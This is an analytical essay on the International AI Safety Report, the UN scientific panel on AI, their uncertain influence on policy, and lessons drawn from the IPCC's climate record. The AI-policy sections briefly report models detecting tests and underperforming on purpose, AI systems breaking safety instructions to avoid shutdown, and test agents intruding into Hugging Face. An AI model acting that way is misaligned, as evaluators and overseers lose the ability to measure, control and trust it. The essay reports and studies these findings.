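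One drawback of the International AI Safety Report is that readers have to draw their own conclusions from it, and they can draw opposite ones. On loss of control, the report states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk but are improving in the relevant areas. An opponent of regulation can quote the first point and a supporter the second.

### Four rounds between 2024 and 2026

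Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses, and later editions kept these categories. The contributors openly disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how likely people were to lose control of it.

The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and introduced the idea of an evidence dilemma. It covered evidence collected up to early December 2024. Within weeks of that cutoff, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did much better than its predecessors at programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it. A yearly report was evidently too slow, so the team issued two short "key updates" in late 2025, one in October on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one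 in November on technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, before a summit in Delhi. Bengio's team added forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. They also limited the report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that the UN panel would look at the broader effects.

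An official body with limited space set aside some present harms to concentrate on frontier risks, which is close to what critics of the extinction statement had feared. But it left those harms to another official body, and it still covered fraud, non-consensual sexual images, job losses and dependence on AI companions.

The findings had changed too. AI agents could now reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release. A government that wanted to know whether the 2023 signatories' concerns were justified would have learned more from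 these findings than from the signatures.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the evidence dilemma. Those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to severe damage. The Safety Report's stated purpose is to inform this choice by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

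One drawback of acting early is that rules can become outdated. The notification rule in Biden's October 2023 order depended on the computing power used to train a model. The 2026 edition reports that improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Biden's rule would have missed much of this progress, although larger training runs still help.

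However, acting too early is easier to correct than acting too late. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order with a signature, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and users can strip out its safeguards. This comparison slightly overstates how easy early action is to reverse, because an act of parliament is harder to undo than an executive order. Still, an unsure government could reasonably put more weight on avoiding the mistake it cannot reverse.

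A government could also choose rules that produce evidence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentioned requirements for developers to show that a model is safe before release. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. These commitments allow people who disagree about the size of a risk to agree on what should happen if it appears. They depend on someone measuring the model honestly, and at present that is usually its developer.

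### What the writers can see

Both assessments review existing research. Neither body can demand documents, test a model on its own authority or question a company's staff. Bengio's team used evidence published before December 2025, and a good deal of it came from AI companies. The team marks references from these companies with an asterisk, and in its table of example systems, 11 of the 12 language models have one. The exception is Apertus, a Swiss public project. Company sources are natural in a list of products, but it matters more that the evidence on some of the worst risks also comes from companies. The evidence on state-linked hackers using AI comes largely from the companies' own security analyses, and the concern about biological weapons rests heavily on tests that the developers ran themselves.

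Companies may leave things out of such publications. They may also exaggerate, though a firm that admits its product might help a terrorist takes some commercial risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its *Preliminary Report* that the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Published scores are also not fully reliable. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or the test may have become too easy to separate a very good model from a better one. Models can also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Methods for testing agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, are immature.

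Neither group can assess a capability that a company has not disclosed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious security flaws in widely used software, and limited access to selected organisations. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out two months earlier, and its evidence ended more than four months before the announcement. The UN panel did cover Mythos, reporting a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a rise in security fixes to the Firefox browser from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. It relied on documents from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. So the panel's members learned of the capability when the public did, after Anthropic had decided to announce it.

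Mozilla's figures provide some outside confirmation, and they exist because Anthropic needed software makers to fix the security holes. A model that greatly sped up its developer's own research would give the company no such reason to involve anyone else, and a review of published work would not reveal it.

Some people close to the Safety Report have access to more information than its writers. Its reviewers include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who could correct a draft from inside knowledge but are not obliged to volunteer information the writers have not found. The institute that runs the secretariat tests unreleased models under agreements with developers, but its role in the report is operational.

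Annual reports can also go out of date quickly. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, by the time the evidence in an annual report is a year old, agents will be able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long as those it describes.

The panel suggests rigorous independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, monitoring after release, and deeper access for trusted evaluators. For example, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest, but only if they have access to that activity. The panel concludes that the evidence dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right scientifically, but each remedy requires a government to act first or a company to agree.

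### The American refusal

The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which named the US Department of Commerce. It came out nine days after Trump's inauguration, so the support dated from the Biden administration. The 2026 list of nominators included China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

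The administration gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. The decision more likely reflected a general withdrawal from international arrangements than dislike of the content. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. At the Security Council the previous September, its science adviser had rejected global governance of AI, and the country was about to vote against the UN panel.

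The refusal was largely symbolic. The writing team included many researchers at American universities, and the big American companies still reviewed the draft. But most of the leading developers are American, and Bengio said that the wider the consensus, the better. American support lasted for one full edition and, like Biden's executive order, did not survive a change of president, even though the report made no demands.

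### Citation and influence

Ministers have willingly associated themselves with the Safety Report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it "an essential tool for policymakers" in his foreword to the 2026 edition. Such praise counts as attention, the lowest step on the scale of response, and a minister gives up nothing by offering it.

The UN panel is probably the official body that uses the International AI Safety Report most. It cites the 2026 edition in at least half a dozen places, including for the evidence dilemma and the remark about developer goodwill. But the panel is partly citing its own members' work, since Bengio co-chairs it and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

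The same overlap exists elsewhere. In June 2025 a working group convened by California's governor drew on the Safety Report in its recommendations on frontier AI, which state legislators then used. The working group's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, belong to the Safety Report's writing group. In Europe, Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the Safety Report's 2025 edition. The code's footnotes do not show this connection.

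A citation shows that an official found a text useful, possibly to support a decision already made. Evidence of influence would be a policy that governments would otherwise not have adopted, or would have written differently. There is little such evidence for the Safety Report. European legislators had settled the text of the AI Act before the interim report appeared. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but the interim report was only a few days old, so officials must have negotiated those promises before anyone could read it. Twelve companies published or updated their frameworks in 2025, but the Seoul promises explain that more easily than the Safety Report does.

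The European code and the California recommendations are more plausible cases of the report's influence. Both concern the details of rules that politicians had already decided on or were seriously considering. A government at that stage needs a list of risks and a view of which safeguards work, and the people who had just spent a year compiling such a list were available. On this evidence, the Safety Report has helped shape rules but done little to make governments want them.

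### How the United Nations created its panel

The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended creating the UN panel. It had spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis, according to the United Nations Information Center (2026). The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments to which the panel reports.

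The resolution calls for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with shorter briefs on particular subjects when the panel thinks them necessary. Members review existing research but do not conduct their own. They may not consider military uses of AI, so they leave out autonomous weapons and military misuse of AI involving chemical and biological weapons.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

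The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the organisation should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN doing this work at all and did not dispute any scientific claim, so a more cautious report would probably not have changed the vote.

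Ukraine and Britain also raised points about independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

The panel met for the first time in March. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who had announced the red lines campaign at the UN six months earlier. Both had taken public positions before joining the panel, as Bengio had before working on the Safety Report. The other members include computer scientists, physicians, economists and a philosopher. Two of them are American and two are Chinese. At the report's launch on 1 July, Ressa said that the panel had written it in about a month and a half, according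 to the United Nations transcript.

### What the panel found

The panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The panel also says such tests are increasingly unreliable, so these scores are better evidence that models are improving than of exactly how capable they are.

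The panel also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. A few firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Citing a UN trade agency, the panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

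The members write that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Ten days after the report came out, OpenAI agents that were being tested began the intrusion into Hugging Face.

Much of the report is about ordinary uses. Software that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes has reached more than 600,000 people in India and saved thousands from preventable blindness, because clinics could then treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice results in mathematics by 48%, but pupils who had relied on it did worse in a later test without it. A version that gave guided hints reduced this harm. The panel also describes AI-generated images of child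 abuse, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, and machine translation into Tigrinya, an East African language, that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

The section on what the panel does not know may be the most useful part of the report for a government. The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Members could draw no firm conclusion about jobs: one study found a relative decline of about 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations, while Danish data showed almost no effect. They also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that few come with any measurement of whether they work, so even a government that the report convinces of the danger would not learn from it which rules to adopt.

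### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, reporters pressed the co-chairs on why the panel makes no policy recommendations. One pointed out that the American government had just made Anthropic withdraw two models and then let it restore them, and asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work very politicised and would "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. The resolution leaves policy discussion to the Global Dialogue, where governments are represented. Ressa argued that the rule against recommendations makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

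Staying out of policy has not won American acceptance for the panel or the Safety Report. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members before the panel had written anything. This approach may still have helped with the 117 governments that voted in favour, several of which would resist advice on how to regulate their own companies.

The members have not kept strictly to the rule either. They write that regulators urgently need to shift their attention from individual pieces of content to the design of systems, that global capacity-building is required, and that a UN platform would be a promising place for companies, governments and scientists to talk. These are mild policy recommendations, and the last one favours the panel's own parent organisation. Secretary-General António Guterres was more direct at the launch, where he told governments "do not wait".

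Some critics think the restraint defeats the purpose. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, credits the panel with confronting the concentration of power but criticizes it for recommending no reform to redistribute it. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, says the problem "was never a lack of evidence, but a lack of political will". If so, further assessments will achieve little. The foundation has a good case on well-documented harms such as sexual deepfakes, where governments do not need another study. Its case is weaker on biological weapons and the capabilities of unreleased models, because the panel's members say they do not know enough about them.

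### What governments did with it in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after publication. It had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The programme included a one-hour plenary session on the panel's report after the opening ceremony, followed by government speeches (eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

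The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary and no binding agreement. Its recurring themes included the AI divide between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation, all of which appear in the panel's report. But developing countries had been asking for a fair share in AI governance long before the report, and repeated the request at the February vote, when China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The overlap may therefore show only that the panel and the governments started with the same concerns. The themes have less to do with the panel's more alarming findings about deception and control.

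On the five-step scale, the panel counts as a new institution, and its report has so far produced attention. It is early to judge, as the next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027 and the panel plans its first comprehensive report for the same year. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the dialogue in the summer of 2026 also had to compete with a G7 summit attended by the heads of AI companies and with China's own conference in Shanghai.

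### The dispute over the panel's independence

The most detailed criticism came from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden two days after the Geneva meeting began. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that independence distinguishes the panel from an interest group, and that its members have asked the public to take that independence on trust. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had herself sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

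Tucker and colleagues are partly concerned about the panel's independence from states, and say it is unclear whether governments can filter the text or set the agenda. Governments appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list, and the report has to be ready for a meeting whose date the panel does not choose. The panel's report partly addresses this concern, stating that the members had full discretion over the content and that each has promised not to take instructions from any government. UN staff helped with the drafting but answered to the panel on matters of substance. The six-week writing period could still have affected the result, because members short of time may drop a contested point instead of settling it.

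Money is another concern. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of a technology fortune. It does not give amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want the itemised disclosure that the European Medicines Agency requires of its experts, whose declarations anyone can search. Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee shows why. Published declarations would let other governments check an allegation like that for themselves. (The Omidyar Network has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published the article and disclosed the grant.)

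Their strongest criticism is that the resolution calls for the panel to record where scientists differ, but the report presents a broad consensus with a note that no member need endorse every point. This is a little unfair to the text as a whole, because readers can see the conflict between the American and Danish employment studies, and between economic forecasts that range from almost no growth in productivity to a tenfold rise in output, but not any disagreement among the members. Ressa said at the launch that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation. A government deciding how much to worry would want to know what some members believed and others refused to accept.

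Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests and then relies on them. This is true of the passage on Mythos but less true of the estimate of how fast agents are improving, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, though Tucker and colleagues would probably call METR "developer-adjacent". They also object that frontier AI and catastrophe receive more attention than existing inequality. The contents do not really support this, as most of the chapters deal with languages, health, schools, work, children and human rights. But the panel never explains how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot settle the question.

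Their remaining objection is that the panel dwells on the weakness of untested instruments instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They fear this will encourage governments to intervene arbitrarily. They cite a June 2026 order in which the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic, with no statutory process, to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order illustrates the kind of intervention they oppose, but it came before the report.

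Tucker and colleagues make modest proposals. They ask the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, keep records of its deliberations, and show competing views with a stated level of confidence. Britain had asked for much the same in February. The panel's members could make these changes themselves before the 2027 report. Pooling funding and separating the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN policy office, would need the consent of member states and the UN Secretariat.

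## The IPCC and climate policy

The UN's AI panel has published one report, so its long-term effect on policy is not yet known. The record on climate change is much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Ursula von der Leyen cited in 2023 as a model for AI, has been reporting to governments since 1990. Its scientists agree on the main points about as firmly as those in any large field, yet the world emits far more carbon dioxide now than it did then.

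### How governments took ownership of the experts

North America suffered a heat wave and a severe drought in the summer of 1988. On 23 June James Hansen, a NASA climatologist, told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the warming trend was not a natural variation, and his testimony made the front pages. The IPCC held its first session that November. A literature review from the foundation Open Philanthropy lists the heat wave among the things that created the will to act on climate, though the timing alone does not show that the heat produced the panel.

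Governments had already decided to create the IPCC before the 1988 heat wave. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, found that the executive council of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, had asked for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, a year before the heat wave. Agrawala allows that the summer of 1988 may have raised interest in the new body. Franz, who studied how climate change reached the international agenda, also counts the American weather as one influence among several, alongside the successful talks on the ozone layer.

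That decision began with an expert warning. In 1985 scientists met at Villach in Austria and concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), wanted to go straight to a treaty and wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific unions also set up a six-member advisory group. It had no money and no duty to report to any government, and one observer compared its members to private consultants.

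American officials could not agree on a reply to Tolba. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the science inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to settle the disputed science first. According to Agrawala, they compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the problem, which let the sceptics delay a decision and the supporters start a process that might end in a treaty. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from running the climate issue as he had run ozone. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the panel's history, gives a wish to control any decision to cut emissions as a likely motive for the American proposal.

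Governments first responded to the Villach warning by taking charge of the experts who gave it. This had an unexpected benefit. Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate convention negotiations, told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, had argued that developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

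### How the panel writes a report

Thousands of scientists volunteer to assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They divide the subject into the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways of limiting it. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments first agree on an outline. Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group choose from the nominees and other experts. The leaders must aim for a range of scientific views, a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors, and normally at least two authors from developing countries in each team.

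Outside experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second, and two to four review editors per chapter oversee the replies to their comments. The number of reviewers is unusually large. Agrawala counts 700 experts from 58 countries for the 1995 volume on impacts. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies once it has accepted the report. Authors must also identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Critics of the UN's AI panel say its first report failed to do this.

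The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. It rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high" according to the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. Where it can quantify the probability, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Ministers can therefore see how findings have become more certain over time. The panel judged it likely in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence unequivocal, without giving a probability.

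Government delegates "approve" the short summary for policymakers, which means that they discuss and agree on every line. They only "accept" the long chapters as a balanced account, without going through the text. For the synthesis report that closes each round, they also work through the longer text about a page at a time, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

Approving an IPCC summary is a political process. *Politics of Approval* reports that delegates often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. In March 2023, 195 delegations spent a week on the synthesis summary, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that succeeded in weakening it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relied on the only media outlet allowed in the room. Governments may also influence reports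 less openly. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report, and they test this on government comments on the latest mitigation summary.

A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary finds it hard to dispute it at the next negotiation. The approval sessions are probably the main reason climate diplomats argue so little about the physics.

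### Four reports and the policies that followed

The first report, in 1990, has the clearest connection to a treaty. The General Assembly had asked the panel in 1988 for possible elements of a climate convention, and the Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, a few months after the report came out. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a paper about a proposed panel on drug-resistant infections, describes the report as the common scientific basis for those talks. *Origin and Design* adds that the working group on responses, which the United States chaired, let governments rehearse their positions before formal talks began. More than 150 countries signed the UN climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The mandate, the dates and Ripert's testimony are together strong evidence that the report influenced the convention. But the convention only asked rich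 countries to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels, with no penalty for failing.

The IPCC's second report did not start the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but it may have affected their outcome. Governments agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate binding targets for rich countries, seven months before the panel concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In July 1996 ministers endorsed the report in a declaration, and the United States said for the first time that it would accept binding targets. Under the protocol, rich countries promised to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The US Senate never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

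Accounts of the 2015 Paris Agreement often credit the fifth report, of 2013–14, with a large part in it. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* describes the Paris pledges as driven by the panel's findings, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* says more cautiously that the report informed the talks. Governments had set the 2015 deadline at Durban in 2011, two years before the first volume appeared. A joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014 and rapidly falling prices for solar panels also helped. The report's influence is easier to see in the agreement's wording. The report had emphasized that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so net emissions have to fall to zero before warming stops. The agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

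The influence of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming is documented in Britain. Governments had requested the report at Paris, largely because small island states wanted a stricter limit than 2°C. It found that staying near 1.5°C would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. A week after publication, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers whether to change the national target, which was then a cut of 80%. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. School strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests in London and a departing prime minister who wanted a legacy may explain why ministers agreed, but the 2050 date and the net-zero target came from the scientists. Britain could also move quickly because its Climate Change Act of 2008 already contained a target that ministers could amend without a new statute.

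Elsewhere the response was mixed. More than 130 countries have since announced net-zero targets, though many of these targets are not set in law. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report they had helped to commission.

Overall, governments have used the IPCC as "the prime scientific input" to climate diplomacy, according to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), and that seems right. In two of the four cases, though, governments had decided to negotiate before the scientists reported, and the reports then helped settle what the text contained. The Safety Report played a similar role in California and in the European code of practice.

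Courts have given IPCC assessments a legal force that governments never intended. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report, which estimated the cuts rich countries would need to make to limit warming to about 2°C but made no recommendations. The ruling counts as enforcement, the highest level on the scale of response.

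The American response has been the least durable. The United States entered the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Donald Trump also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and the UN climate convention. Britain's net-zero target, which a Conservative government passed, is still law, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

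### Emissions since 1990

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. The IPCC's figure, which includes other greenhouse gases and deforestation, rose by 54% between 1990 and 2019, to 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, but China's carbon dioxide emissions have more than quadrupled.

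Emissions could have grown faster without these policies, so the totals do not show that the policies failed. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries and found that climate laws were associated with 5.9 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2016 than would otherwise have been emitted. That is more than the United States emitted that year. Their method cannot fully separate the effect of a law from the effect of the political mood that produced it.

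Annika Stechemesser and colleagues used a stricter test in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They searched 1,500 policies in 41 countries for sudden large drops in emissions and found 63 cases, with a combined reduction of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Their search would miss a law that works gradually, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) notes that the IPCC's sixth report still dealt mostly with future policies, despite 30 years of experience with past ones. It adds that earlier reports had promoted some models that made cutting emissions look easy and cheap.

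Annual growth in greenhouse gas emissions slowed from 2.1% in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s. UNEP estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from the 3°C to 3.5°C projected at the time of the Paris conference. This is real progress, but it is small given that scientists issued their first joint warning in 1985.

### Why agreement among scientists did not bring fast cuts

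Agrawala thinks the climate science of 1985 was at least as strong as the ozone science on which governments based a convention that year. The difference was cost, because any serious cut in emissions meant rebuilding the energy systems that most economies depend on. No coalition of powerful governments wanted a climate treaty, either.

The people who would pay for emissions cuts were also different from those who would benefit. Coal miners, oil companies and drivers bear the cost of a carbon tax immediately and know it. Most of the benefit goes to people in other countries or not yet born, who have no vote. Each government also gains if others cut emissions while it does not. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, a position senators could support without disputing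 the science.

Much of the later progress came when the cost of cutting emissions fell. The price of solar power dropped by about 85% in the 2010s, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories, and governments that had resisted emissions cuts began to compete for the new industries. Scientific assessments can estimate such costs but do little to lower them.

Fossil fuel companies spent money to persuade the public that scientists disagreed about climate change, although their own researchers knew better. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) showed that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by ExxonMobil scientists from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science".

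### The fight over the 1995 report

The best-documented attack on an IPCC report targeted chapter 8 of the 1995 volume on physical science, which dealt with whether people had already changed the climate. The American climate scientist Benjamin Santer led the team that wrote it. When delegates met in Madrid that November to approve the summary, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any strong statement. After a long argument over the adjective, delegates settled on a "discernible" human influence. Santer then revised the chapter to answer comments from reviewers and governments, and dropped a closing summary that the other chapters did not have.

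The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal, car and electricity companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" in May 1996. In June Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a worse corruption of peer review. He had not attended the Madrid meeting and was not a climate scientist. Santer and some forty colleagues replied that the rules required authors to revise after review, and the panel's leaders confirmed that the changes were proper. Later reports strengthened the conclusion.

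The coalition's own advisers had told it much the same. In a draft primer from 1995, which *The New York Times* reported in 2009, they wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". They also rejected the leading contrarian theories of the time. The group left that passage out of the version it circulated.

The affair had little effect on the science and an uncertain effect on policy. Seitz's article did not stop the Clinton administration from accepting binding targets a few weeks later. The longer-term damage is harder to measure, but doubt about the science let President George W. Bush make his economic objections to the Kyoto Protocol sound prudent. When he rejected the protocol in March 2001, he cited the harm to the economy, the exemption of developing countries, and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge".

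*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, makes industry-funded doubt central to the story of climate policy. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* disputes that this was the main obstacle, and adds that uncertainty is a good reason to cut emissions, just as people insure houses without knowing that they will burn. Comparing countries supports Asterisk's view. Chinese leaders faced no such campaign and still built coal plants, and the US Senate's unanimous vote was about money. In the United States, though, the campaigns probably help to explain why climate became a party question, which is why American commitments now last only as long as a presidency.

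The panel protected itself by changing its procedures. In 1999 it adopted new rules, including the role of review editor. In 2010, after journalists exposed errors in the 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, an outside review led to new procedures for correcting errors and describing uncertainty, according to a March 2026 IPCC paper for its members. The rules have made the panel harder to discredit, but *Origin and Design* notes that they have also made its work slower and more complicated.

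### Whether weather disasters moved policy faster

Climate change has caused many visible disasters, but these do not necessarily achieve more than expert warnings. The European heat wave of August 2003 killed about 70,000 people. The European Union adopted its emissions trading system, still its main climate policy, two months later, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2001. The heat wave did lead France to set up a warning system for hot weather by the next summer. Governments responded to the deaths by protecting people from heat, which is cheaper than cutting emissions and benefits their own voters.

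Even that kind of response is unreliable. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021). After allowing for income and the initial quality of each country's policies, they found that countries with more frequent or deadlier disasters did not improve their preparations more than others.

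Studies find that wildfires and hurricanes increase support for environmental policy, but only among some voters and legislators. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger used the timing of Californian wildfires to estimate that people living within 5 km of a recent fire were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to support costly climate measures on the ballot. The effect almost disappeared at 15 km and was close to zero in Republican areas. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (2019), Stefano Gagliarducci, Daniele Paserman and Eleonora Patacchini found that members of the US Congress were more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district. The change lasted, but it came mostly from members with safe seats or strong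 environmental records, and it lost them votes at the next election.

These disasters draw attention, but they do some of the other jobs of an incident badly, because a storm has no single culprit and a victim who already doubts climate change can put it down to bad weather. The Californian result suggests that a disaster persuades people who have already accepted the expert account. Years of assessments may therefore help make a later disaster politically useful.

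### Whether the panel played the danger down

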